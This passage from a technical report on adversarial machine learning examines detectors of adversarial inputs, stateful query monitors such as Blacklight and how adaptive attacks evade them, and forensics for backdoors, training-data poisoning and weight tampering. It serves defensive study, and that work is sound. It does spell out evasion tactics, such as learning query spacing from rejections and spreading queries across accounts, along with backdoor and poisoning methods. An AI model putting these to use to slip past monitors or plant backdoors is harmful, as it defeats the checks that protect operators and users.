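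With CADE added, larger changes could make the attack less successful. These moved the files well past the classifier's boundary, but also produced feature values unlike any in the training data, so CADE's autoencoder placed the files far from the centre of the harmless class. Transcendent protected less against large changes because it measures distance from a boundary between the classes, which means a file far on the harmless side counts as typical even if it resembles no real harmless file. The attack succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's own last layer instead of a separately trained autoencoder, so a drift detector helps more if it represents files differently from the classifier it protects.

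Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in poisoning. Their attacker planted a backdoor by adding correctly labelled harmless files with a hidden pattern to the training data. Adding more of these files sometimes lowered the joint success rate. This happened because the autoencoder had to distinguish the files from one another and there was too little room near the centre of the harmless class, so it placed files with the pattern further away.

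These attackers, though, had no access to the real models, and computed each perturbation against a substitute for either the classifier or the autoencoder, never both together. An attacker with that access who used the method of Bryniarski and colleagues could stop enlarging a feature once the classifier's output had changed, and CADE would probably detect far fewer of the perturbed inputs.

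## Judging a claim that a detector works

Adaptive attacks have exposed many false claims about detectors, but they take skill and time to build, so defenders need a quicker way to spot implausible claims from the published figures. Tramèr (2022) provides one in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that a robust detector can be used to build a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large, though this classifier would be far too slow to run.

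### How a detector becomes a classifier

In the theorem, a detector is a complete system that either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it meets two conditions. It must label x itself correctly, and for each other picture within ε of x, it must either give the same label or reject the picture. The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. The system's robust accuracy with detection is the share of test pictures on which it meets both conditions.

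The classifier first runs the detector on an input x̂, which an attacker may have perturbed. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier outputs the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that picture's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust on a cat picture x at 8/255, and an attacker changes x by at most 4/255 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be "cat", because x̂ lies within 8/255 of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because the original picture lies within 4/255 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The classifier can't tell which picture is the original, and may find another accepted picture x′ first. But by the triangle inequality,

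d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255

so x′ is also within 8/255 of x, where every accepted picture has the label "cat". For a single pixel value, the attacker might raise 120 to 124. The search then covers values from 120 to 128, all within 8 of the original.

The argument applies to every picture on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the detector's robust accuracy at ε. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one.

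The search makes the classifier slow. With a limit of 4 brightness levels, the search may have to cover 9³⁰⁷² versions of a CIFAR-10 picture. Gradient descent might find an accepted version quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A defender can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of a picture that the classifier labels differently. If this detector accepted a perturbed picture with the wrong label, the point halfway between that picture and the original would also have the wrong label, so the classifier would not be robust at ε/2. This detector also needs an impractical search, and its accuracy on clean pictures may fall as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

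### Checking published results

Few designers report robust accuracy with detection, but a reader can usually estimate what their figures imply:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean inputs)

One detector for CIFAR-10 had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks at an L2 distance of 4.0, and had a clean error rate of 5%. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which is a lower limit because some pictures may count towards more than one kind of error. By the theorem, a classifier could achieve the same accuracy at a distance of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of achieved 10%.

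The reported results of a 2018 detector based on the Mahalanobis distance imply that it has at least 81% robust accuracy at 20/255 on CIFAR-10, and therefore that a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 exists. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison achieved 59%. The best in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison achieves 75.28% at the easier budget of 8/255, so the implied classifier would still be a record.

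Tramèr converted the results of 14 detectors in this way. Twelve implied a classifier more robust than any known, usually by a wide margin. The table shows three of the twelve and the two exceptions.

| Detector | Test set and budget | Implied accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
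| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Noise test | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Attribution-based test | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

The smallest excess was 7% against 5%, which would arouse little suspicion by itself. At the other extreme, one MNIST detector reportedly performed well at an L2 distance of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to change an image that much can often replace a 3 with a real 8. Tramèr attributes most of the implausible claims to tests that used only fixed attacks, or adaptive attacks that were too weak.

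A detector can pass this check and still be useless. The noise test passed even though adaptive attacks had already reduced its detection rate to zero. A more recent detector, from *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 88.9% of AutoAttack's examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With a clean error rate of 7.5%, that implies a classifier with about 76% robust accuracy at 4/255, just below the 79% in Tramèr's comparison. When Yun and colleagues attacked the detector's score as well, the system withstood attacks on only 21% to 23% of the pictures it had classified correctly before the attack.

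### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector, even if every equally robust classifier needs an impractical search. Tramèr is sceptical of such detectors because he also thinks extra computing time wouldn't make classifiers much more robust. He notes that adversarial training already achieves 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new images, for which more data seems to matter more than more computation.

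*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives some formal support to the opposite view. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues constructed a task on which a defender who computes further after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with similar resources. But they designed the task for the proof, and it involves generating answers, many of which may be valid. The result makes Tramèr's judgement less certain, but it doesn't show that any image detector benefits from further computation.

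The factor of two also allows detectors to do better than classifiers at the same perturbation size. A detector could reach 79% at 8/255, where classifiers do worse, and only match the best classifier's 79% at 4/255. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 and a practical detector with 37% at 8/255. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) describes detection as being as difficult as building a defence, but omits both the factor of two and the computing time.

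A defender may also do better by adapting the model to the inputs it has to label. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained on unlabelled test images and allowed the system to reject inputs. They achieved 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite. The method requires collecting a batch of inputs and training on it before answering.

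The proof also doesn't cover stickers and other patches if their size is measured by the number of adjoining pixels changed. Two patches in different corners each count as small, but the difference between the two altered pictures doesn't fit inside one small patch, so the triangle inequality fails.

### When attacks are rare

Even a detector that withstands adaptive attacks may be impractical if nearly all its alarms are false. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 99 attacks and 49,995 of the 999,900 legitimate inputs. Only 99 of the 50,094 flagged inputs, or about 0.2%, are attacks. In general, the share is

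p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the proportion of inputs that are adversarial, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Detecting every attack would add only one to the 99. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Judging an alarm by the detector's error rates alone, without considering how rare attacks are, is known as the base-rate fallacy. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson warned about it in 2000 when writing about detecting intruders on computer networks. According to Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far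 more false positives than its developers had expected, which they later traced to the base rate.

A detector's precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, is higher on a test set with many attacks than it would be where attacks are rare. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports precision on a set in which half the images are adversarial, with a target false positive rate of 2%. A detector that caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of clean inputs would have a precision of 98% on that set, but 0.5% if one input in 10,000 were an attack.

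### Choosing a threshold and a response

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Yun and colleagues give detection rates at several settings for the fast gradient sign method at 8/255, with an attacker who ignores the detector. Applied to the same million queries, they give these daily totals:

| False positive rate | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | False alarms per attack caught |
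|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 9,999 | 173 |
| 5% | 87 | 49,995 | 576 |
| 10% | 95 | 99,990 | 1,048 |

Moving from 1% to 5% catches 29 more attacks but raises 39,996 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least 1,370 times as harmful as a false alarm. For the move from 5% to 10%, it would have to be about 5,800 times as harmful. Yun and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the setting that guarantees a minimum overall accuracy. For this attack, the rule selects 10% if the defender knows nothing about how common attacks are, but 1% if at most one input in a hundred is adversarial.

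How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to a flagged input. If the service in the example blocks it, a 5% false positive rate means the service refuses 49,995 legitimate requests a day. Someone who sends ten ordinary pictures would have about a 40% chance of having at least one refused. Blocking also gives attackers feedback, so they can keep altering an input until the system accepts it.

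Human review avoids most wrong refusals. Reviewers only have to label the picture, not recognise an attack, and a perturbation too small to notice won't mislead them. But reviewing 50,094 pictures at 30 seconds each takes 417 hours, a full day's work for 52 people. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would take about 84 hours. Review is also too slow for a vehicle that needs an answer in a fraction of a second.

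A third possibility is to send flagged inputs to a slower or more robust model. On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained classifier is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary one. If flagged images were no harder than average, using the robust model for them would cause about 2,950 extra mistakes a day, compared with about 59,000 if it handled every query. It would also label about three quarters of the 99 detected attacks correctly, even if the attacker had prepared for it with a budget of 8/255. Blocking would stop all 99, so the better choice depends on whether the 25 or so attacks that the robust model mislabels would do more harm than tens of thousands of refusals. *AdvQDet* (2024), which looks for suspiciously similar queries, returns a stored earlier answer instead of blocking the query, so a legitimate user still gets a reply.

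### Tests before relying on a detector

The first requirement is an attack on the complete system. Vashagh and Razavi-Far recommend attacking each detector directly, checking that the perturbations stay within the limit, and reporting how often the attacks succeed. One adaptive attack isn't enough. Yun and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 33.7% for their own system with the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues, but only 21% to 23% when they minimised a weighted sum of the two goals.

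Defenders also need evidence that the attack is strong enough. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a test that plants adversarial examples for the attack to find, described in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They keep most of the defended network but replace its last layer with a new two-class layer. For each test picture, they train this layer to separate slightly perturbed copies from copies perturbed as much as the budget allows. The most perturbed copies are then known adversarial examples, and an attack fails the test if it finds one for fewer than 95% of the pictures.

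A detector needs two versions of this test. In the regular one, the detector accepts the planted examples. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass if the detector rarely rejects anything near the picture. The inverted version therefore plants examples that the detector rejects and reverses its decisions, so that the attack has to find rejected inputs. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed. For one detector, the original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues built an attack that scored 0.99 and cut the system's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. Passing doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, because two flawed ones passed. In one of them, the attack targeted the classifier's own answer instead of the true label, and so sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes.

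A detector and classifier together should also withstand more attacks than the classifier alone. Yun and colleagues combined their detector with an adversarially trained classifier whose robust accuracy was 55.9%, and the combination withstood 83.1% of adaptive attacks. The detector caught 73% of the attacks overall. If it had caught the same share of those that fooled the classifier, the combination would have withstood 88.1%. The attacks that fooled the classifier were therefore harder to detect than the rest, and the overall detection rate alone would have overstated the detector's value.

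Designers often summarise results as an AUC, the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. A high AUC can hide complete failure at a usable threshold. If every attack scores above 99% of clean inputs but below the other 1%, the AUC is 0.99, yet a detector set to a false positive rate of 0.5% catches no attacks. Defenders should ask for the detection rate at the false positive rate they can tolerate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), on detectors for prompts designed to get round a language model's restrictions, uses fixed false positive rates of 5% and 1% for this reason. It also checks whether thresholds chosen on curated data hold for more realistic traffic.

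A defender has to set the threshold using their own legitimate inputs. When Yun and colleagues set theirs for a 5% false positive rate on clean photographs, it flagged 35% of photographs with random noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Recalculating it on pictures of each kind brought the rates back to about 5%. With a threshold based on 100 pictures, the false positive rate on new pictures typically varied by two percentage points from one sample to another, and with 2,500 it varied by a quarter of a point. Their method sorts the scores of n legitimate inputs and cannot guarantee a false positive rate below 1/(n + 1). In the example, about half the alarms would be real at a rate of 0.01%. To guarantee that rate, a defender needs at least 9,999 legitimate inputs, and new ones whenever the cameras, the users or the classifier change.

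## Watching sequences of queries for an attack in progress

An attacker who sees only the classifier's answers often has to submit thousands of slightly different versions of one picture to produce a single adversarial example. The service that runs the classifier receives all of them and can look for this pattern, which a detector that examines one input at a time would miss.

### Finding a direction from answers alone

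If the service returns scores, the attacker can measure slopes. They pick a random direction u, submit the picture moved a small distance σ along u and then the same distance the other way, and compare the two scores s. One direction reveals little, so they try many and average the results:

estimated gradient = average of [ (s(x + σu) − s(x − σu)) / 2σ ] · u

The attacker averages the directions, counting those that raise the score as positive and those that lower it as negative. This average approximates the gradient, which the attacker can use in projected gradient descent. The NES attack works this way.

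If the service returns only a label, most small changes to a picture leave the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from them. The attacker therefore starts at the decision boundary, which they find by repeatedly halving the gap between a cat picture and a dog picture. Suppose they raise or lower each of two pixel values there by one unit. The changes (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) give "dog", while (−1, +1) and (−1, −1) give "cat". Reversing the signs of the two "cat" changes and averaging all four gives (1, 0), so raising the first value leads towards "dog" and the second value makes no difference. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates a direction like this from many random changes to the whole picture, takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary and repeats.

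In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) measured how many queries such attacks need. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class and could use up to 100,000 queries.

| Attack | Answers used | Average queries, CIFAR-10 | Average queries, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 12,621 | 11,201 |
| ECO | scores | 16,887 | 11,304 |
| NES, label-only version | labels | 67,126 | 63,492 |
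| Boundary Attack | labels | 6,082 | 67,356 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | labels | 1,205 | 12,402 |
| SurFree | labels | 1,396 | 8,783 |

The last three attacks had an L2 limit and the others an L∞ limit, so the table doesn't show that labels are more useful than scores. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer usually needs fewer queries. In all the attacks, many queries were nearly identical to each other. On ImageNet, the average L2 distance between consecutive queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two ordinary pictures.

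### Detectors that watch each account

Stateful detection keeps a record of past queries and compares each new one with it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first such detector for attacks that search for adversarial examples. A small network, the similarity encoder, turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. The detector computes the average distance from the new list to its 50 nearest neighbours among the same account's earlier queries. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account. The threshold would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if someone submitted them all in random order.

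Comparing pixel values directly would be easy to evade, because a slight rotation changes thousands of them. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to minimise

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(a) − E(b)‖²)

where x and x′ are two versions of one picture, a and b are different pictures, and m is a margin. The first term draws versions of the same picture together, and the second pushes different pictures at least m apart.

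The Boundary Attack triggered an average of 288 detections before it succeeded, so an attacker would have needed roughly that many accounts. Label-only NES triggered 6,377. The most effective disguise that Chen and colleagues tried, a network trained to alter each query without changing its label, reduced NES's detections to 97.

PRADA, an earlier account monitor, instead detects attempts to steal a model by training a copy on its answers. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), who designed it, expected the distances between an ordinary client's queries to follow a normal distribution. Artificial queries made by altering earlier ones distort this distribution, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distortion is large enough. It detected every model-stealing attack known at the time without a false positive, but an attacker can add dummy queries to restore the distribution.

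### Blacklight's fingerprints

An attacker can open many accounts, so Blacklight compares each query with those from every account. It uses hashes to do this quickly. A hash function turns data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data.

Blacklight first rounds each pixel value x coarsely:

⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / 50⌋

The salt is a secret random number, chosen separately for each position in the picture. If the salt is 40, a value of 120 becomes (120 + 40)/50, which rounds down to 3. A value of 126 also becomes 3, so most small changes disappear.

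The program then writes the rounded values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so it has 3,053 overlapping runs. Blacklight hashes each run with another secret salt, sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint. This works like a random sample of the runs, except that the same picture always produces the same sample.

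Finally, Blacklight looks up the 50 hashes in a table of past queries and counts how many match each earlier picture. If more than 25 match any one picture, the service rejects the new query. It doesn't ban the account, so a legitimate user loses only one answer to a false alarm.

Suppose an attacker changes every value in a picture by one brightness level. About 2% of the values cross a rounding boundary, so a run of 20 values has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of staying the same. About 33 of the 50 hashes should then match, which is enough to reject the query. Two unrelated photographs share hardly any hashes.

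Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four tasks, and it detected every one. Detection usually took 2 to 8 queries, but took 18 to 42 for the Boundary Attack. Blacklight flagged 64% to 95% of the Boundary Attack's queries and at least 96.8% of the queries in each of the other attacks. No attacker who persisted after rejections succeeded within 100,000 queries. The table compares the three detectors against HopSkipJumpAttack on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who opens a new account after each ban.

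| Detector | Queries before detection | Attack queries flagged | Attacks that succeeded | Search time with a million stored queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 52 | 1.7% | 100% | 12 seconds |
| PRADA | 111 | 0.9% | 100% | 3.4 seconds |
| Blacklight | 7 | 97.1% | 0% | 4–8 milliseconds |

The comparison is unfair to the detector by Chen and colleagues, which they designed to make attacks expensive rather than to stop every query. It also needs less storage, about 0.5 GB per million queries against up to 2 GB for Blacklight. Blacklight searches its records faster, which makes it practical to check all accounts together. To limit storage, the defender clears Blacklight's table periodically, for example once a day, and chooses new salts. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next daily reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack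 tested.

False positives depend on how similar the legitimate pictures are to one another. Blacklight flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet pictures, the same average share of Flickr photographs found with a single search word, and 1.74% of frames from YouTube videos of faces. At a rate of 0.37%, a service with a million legitimate queries a day would refuse 3,700 of them, compared with 50,000 for a single-input detector with a false positive rate of 5%.

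Fixed cameras are a harder case. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, submitted 100 sequences of 50 camera stills to Blacklight, which flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. Counting whole sequences rather than single frames probably explains part of the difference, and the unchanging background probably explains much of the rest.

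### What attackers learn from rejections

Li and colleagues designed adaptive attacks of their own. One, in which the attacker knew all of Blacklight's settings except the secret salts, never succeeded. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, got very different results when they adapted six existing attacks and tested them against four stateful detectors. On CIFAR-10, none of the original attacks succeeded against Blacklight, but the adapted ones succeeded on 81% to 99% of pictures. On ImageNet, the adapted attacks succeeded on 38% to 100%. For every detector and dataset, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

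Each rejection weakens this defence because it shows the attacker that a query was too close to an earlier one. After enough rejections, the attacker can judge how much spacing the detector requires. The attacker can then space queries further apart than attacks normally do and still find a useful direction, though less precisely. The extra queries would cost only $1 to $18 at the prices of online services.

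When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight reject queries that were less alike, forcing attackers to space them further apart, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Some of the trade-off between detection and false positives is unavoidable, because Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

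Chen and colleagues suggested cancelling accounts after a delay, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm. A service that rejects queries one by one can't hide this. Li and colleagues considered returning misleading answers instead, but these would take much more computation and record-keeping.

Attackers using newer methods may not need to study the detector. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a label-only attack that Blacklight never detected on ImageNet, though it detected competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time.

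### Looking for a trend in the scores

The detector that Lee and colleagues proposed in June 2026 adds a second kind of evidence. It first groups similar queries, using a looser test than Blacklight's and additional randomness. It then examines how the classifier's scores change within each group. During an attack, the probability of the original class might go from 0.92 to 0.90, 0.87, 0.83 and 0.78, because each query builds on earlier answers. For stills from a camera, it might go from 0.91 to 0.88, 0.92, 0.87 and 0.90, with no trend. The Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation over time, computes

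Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k)

where n is the number of queries in the group and rₖ is the correlation between scores k queries apart. If Q is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the detector flags the group. Groups need at least 15 queries.

In the test with camera stills, this detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It was slower than Blacklight, taking an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. In longer mixed streams, its false positive rate averaged 6% on ImageNet. It used about 25 MB of memory, partly because it discards old groups when it runs out of space.

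The evidence that the detector stops adaptive attacks is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied Feng and colleagues' method to two attacks, and neither succeeded against the new detector within 50,000 queries. But in the same experiment, neither succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for them. The CIFAR-10 test was therefore probably too weak to distinguish a good detector from a poor one. The ImageNet result is stronger evidence, because the attacks beat Blacklight there 35% and 55% of the time. Lee and colleagues didn't test an attacker who also tries to hide the trend in the scores. A gradual change in daylight could also produce a trend in a harmless camera feed.

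### Attacks that leave no sequence

These detectors have nothing to compare if an attacker computes an adversarial example on another model and submits it once. The other model may be a leaked copy, a public model for the same task, or a substitute that the attacker trained on the service's answers. Juuti and colleagues cite the last of these as one reason to detect model stealing. PRADA can catch the stealing when the attacker makes queries by perturbing earlier ones. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA misses KnockoffNets, which submits ordinary pictures from other datasets. Blacklight would probably miss it too, because such pictures are no more alike than those of legitimate users.

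A service therefore needs a separate defence against transferred examples. Chen and colleagues combined their detector with ensemble adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples made on several other models. The success rate of one-step attacks transferred from another network fell from 73.8% to 14.4%. This was about the same as the new classifier's error rate on clean pictures, but that rate had itself risen from 7.8% to 14.6%.

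Spreading queries over many accounts defeats detectors that keep a separate record for each account. Feng and colleagues completed unmodified attacks against Chen and colleagues' detector with an average of 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack. A shared record removes this advantage only for queries that the detector recognises as similar, and only until the next reset.

Someone who wants any misclassified picture, rather than an altered version of a particular one, doesn't need an attack. If the classifier is 92% accurate, they can expect to find a mistake after trying about 13 ordinary pictures.

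### What the logs contribute to an investigation

Query logs are useful even if the attack succeeds. From a group of near-identical queries, an investigator can learn which picture the attacker wanted to alter, which wrong answer they were after, when they started and which accounts they used. The last query to receive the wrong answer is probably the finished adversarial example, which the defender can test on other model versions. If no such group came before a misclassified picture, the attacker may have prepared it on another model.

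An investigator can use Blacklight's hashes to link two queries but can't reconstruct the pictures from them, and each reset deletes the hashes. The service therefore also has to keep the pictures, times, accounts and answers. A million uncompressed pictures of 224 by 224 pixels take up about 150 GB. If the service kept only flagged pictures, the wrongly flagged ones would take up about 0.6 GB at a false positive rate of 0.37%, and the attack's own queries would add to that.

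Keeping only flagged pictures also reduces the privacy risk of storing what users submit, a concern Chen and colleagues raise. But the service would then lose the queries that an adapted attack got past the detector, which are often the ones an investigator most needs. A service can limit both problems by keeping all queries for a few days and flagged ones for longer.

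## Finding out what was attacked and when an earlier version repairs it

Query logs can show who sent a misclassified input and what they tried first, but the model itself may also have been tampered with. Suppose a stop sign has a small yellow sticker on it, and a road-sign classifier labels it as a speed limit. The attacker may have computed the sticker's pattern to fool a model that nobody had altered. They may instead have planted the sticker in the training data as a backdoor trigger, or changed the model's weights after training. They may also have stolen the weights beforehand, which would have made the pattern much easier to compute. These cases need different repairs, and restoring an earlier version of the model helps with only some of them.

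### Diagnosing the fault

Altered weights are the easiest cause to confirm. *Development-time threats*, from the software security organisation OWASP, advises developers to record a checksum of the approved weights after training and check the weights against it before each deployment and update. A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole file, and if it is a cryptographic hash, changing a single weight changes the number. If the numbers differ, the investigator runs the approved copy on the same stop sign. A correct answer points to the altered weights as the cause. The operator has to store the checksum separately from the model, or an intruder who replaces the model can replace the checksum too.

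A matching fingerprint doesn't rule out poisoning, because poisoning puts the fault into the weights during training, before they are approved. The investigator can look for a backdoor by putting the sticker on other signs, since a backdoor trigger works on most pictures, while a perturbation computed for one picture usually fails on others. This test isn't conclusive, because an attacker can also optimise a sticker to fool an unpoisoned model on many pictures. Accuracy figures help only with crude poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks meant to make a model useless usually cause a large drop in the standard measures, but targeted attacks change the answers to only a few chosen inputs.

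Theft changes neither the model's weights nor its answers, so the evidence is in access records, such as an unexplained download of the model file, or in long runs of queries that cover many kinds of input. An adversarial example that succeeds at the first attempt is a weaker sign of theft. Some thefts leave no queries to find. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers recovered simple networks from a device's electromagnetic emissions.

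A direct test can also distinguish poisoning from evasion. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) split the training data into two groups and make the model forget each in turn. If poisoning caused the error, it should persist when the model forgets a group that contains no poisoned data. An ordinary adversarial example depends on the exact position of the decision boundary, so forgetting either group should disrupt it. They tried the test on 100 examples for each combination of four evasion attacks and five datasets, and on 100 ordinary mistakes per dataset. It attributed none of these roughly 2,500 errors to poisoning.

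| What happened | Main evidence | Does rollback remove the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed inputs | Weights match the fingerprint; the unaltered input gets the right answer | No, because the attacker changed nothing in the model |
| Stolen weights | Unexplained file access or mass querying; a copy turns up elsewhere | No, because the attacker keeps the copy |
| Poisoned training data, including backdoors | Weights match; a trigger works on many inputs, or accuracy falls after retraining | Yes, if the saved version predates the poisoned data |
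| Altered weights | Weights don't match; the approved copy answers correctly | Yes, if the saved copy is intact |
| Compromised base model | Every version built on the base has the same fault | Only by returning to a version built on something else |

An incident may involve more than one of these. An intruder who could alter the deployed weights could probably also have copied them, and rollback would repair only the alteration.

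### Why the date of the compromise matters

Rollback repairs poisoning or tampering if the restored version was saved before the attack. It does not protect against perturbed inputs, because they exploit a weakness that ordinary training produces in every version.

If an intruder tampered with the model file, the operator can restore the approved version and lose nothing, because the training data were sound. The operator still has to close the route the intruder used.

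Poisoning takes more work to repair. For example, an operator might retrain a malware classifier every month on all the files collected so far, receive poisoned files in March, and discover the backdoor in June. The February version has no backdoor, but it was not trained on the malware of the past four months. Retraining it on the full collection would restore the backdoor. The operator therefore needs a trustworthy copy of the February version, evidence that the poisoning began in March, and a clean version of the data collected since.

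Known attacks have mostly hit systems that keep learning in this way. Vassilev and colleagues list three such attacks. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was learning from them, and Microsoft took it down after less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted slightly varied samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform to make the VirusTotal service misclassify that family. Microsoft could have restored Tay as it was at launch, but the same users could then have poisoned it again.

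Slow poisoning makes it hard to tell when an attack began. Some detectors that protect industrial plants retrain on data from normal operation because the plant's signals drift. An attacker who controls a sensor can exploit this retraining by gradually shifting the sensor's readings. Suppose the detector raises an alarm above a certain pressure, and the attacker's readings raise that limit by 1% at each weekly retraining. After 20 weeks the limit is 22% too high, although each version differs from the previous one by only 1%. If the operator keeps only the last ten weeks of versions, even the oldest has a limit about 10% too high. Comparing the current version with a much older one would reveal the shift, but the operator would still have to decide how much of it was ordinary drift.

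If the base model was compromised, no earlier version is clean. Many organisations download a large pretrained network and adapt it to their own task, often by retraining only the last few layers. Vassilev and colleagues describe "latent" backdoors designed to survive this adaptation. Every version the organisation has saved then contains the backdoor, even though its own training data are clean. In another kind of attack, the backdoor is in the network's structure rather than its weights, so replacing the weights may not remove it. Vassilev and colleagues call protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem.

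### Tracing the harmful training data

A defender who can identify the poisoned samples knows when they arrived and what to remove before retraining. Shan and colleagues tried using influence functions, a standard statistical method, to estimate how much each training sample contributed to the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the method found poisoned samples with precision and recall below 69% (recall is the share of poisoned samples found). On ImageNet, it hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. A single poisoned sample has little effect because the attack needs many of them together.

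Their own method therefore works with groups. For each training sample x, it computes

∇_θ ℓ(F(x), NULL)

where F is the poisoned model, θ stands for the weights of its last layer, and NULL is an answer that gives every class the same probability. This gradient shows how the weights would move if the model had to forget x. Samples with similar effects lie close together, and a clustering program divides them into two groups. The defender then makes a copy of the model, F⁻, forget one group D₁. The group counts as innocent if

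ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

where xₐ is the misclassified input and yₐ is the wrong label. In words, the model is at least as sure of the attacker's answer without this group as with it. The method sets the innocent group aside, splits the remainder again, and stops when it can remove nothing more.

For a backdoor on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the wrong label was 0.09, a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean group lowered the loss to 0.02 (about 98%), while unlearning the poisoned group raised it to 6.91 (0.1%). With a gap this wide, there is rarely any doubt about whether a group is poisoned.

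| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Time on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square as trigger | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 minutes |
| Optimised trigger | 2.6 million face photographs | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 minutes |
| Real eyeglasses as trigger | 762 face photographs | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 minutes |
| Correctly labelled poison, no trigger | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 minutes |
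| Backdoor in a malware classifier | 600,000 files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes |

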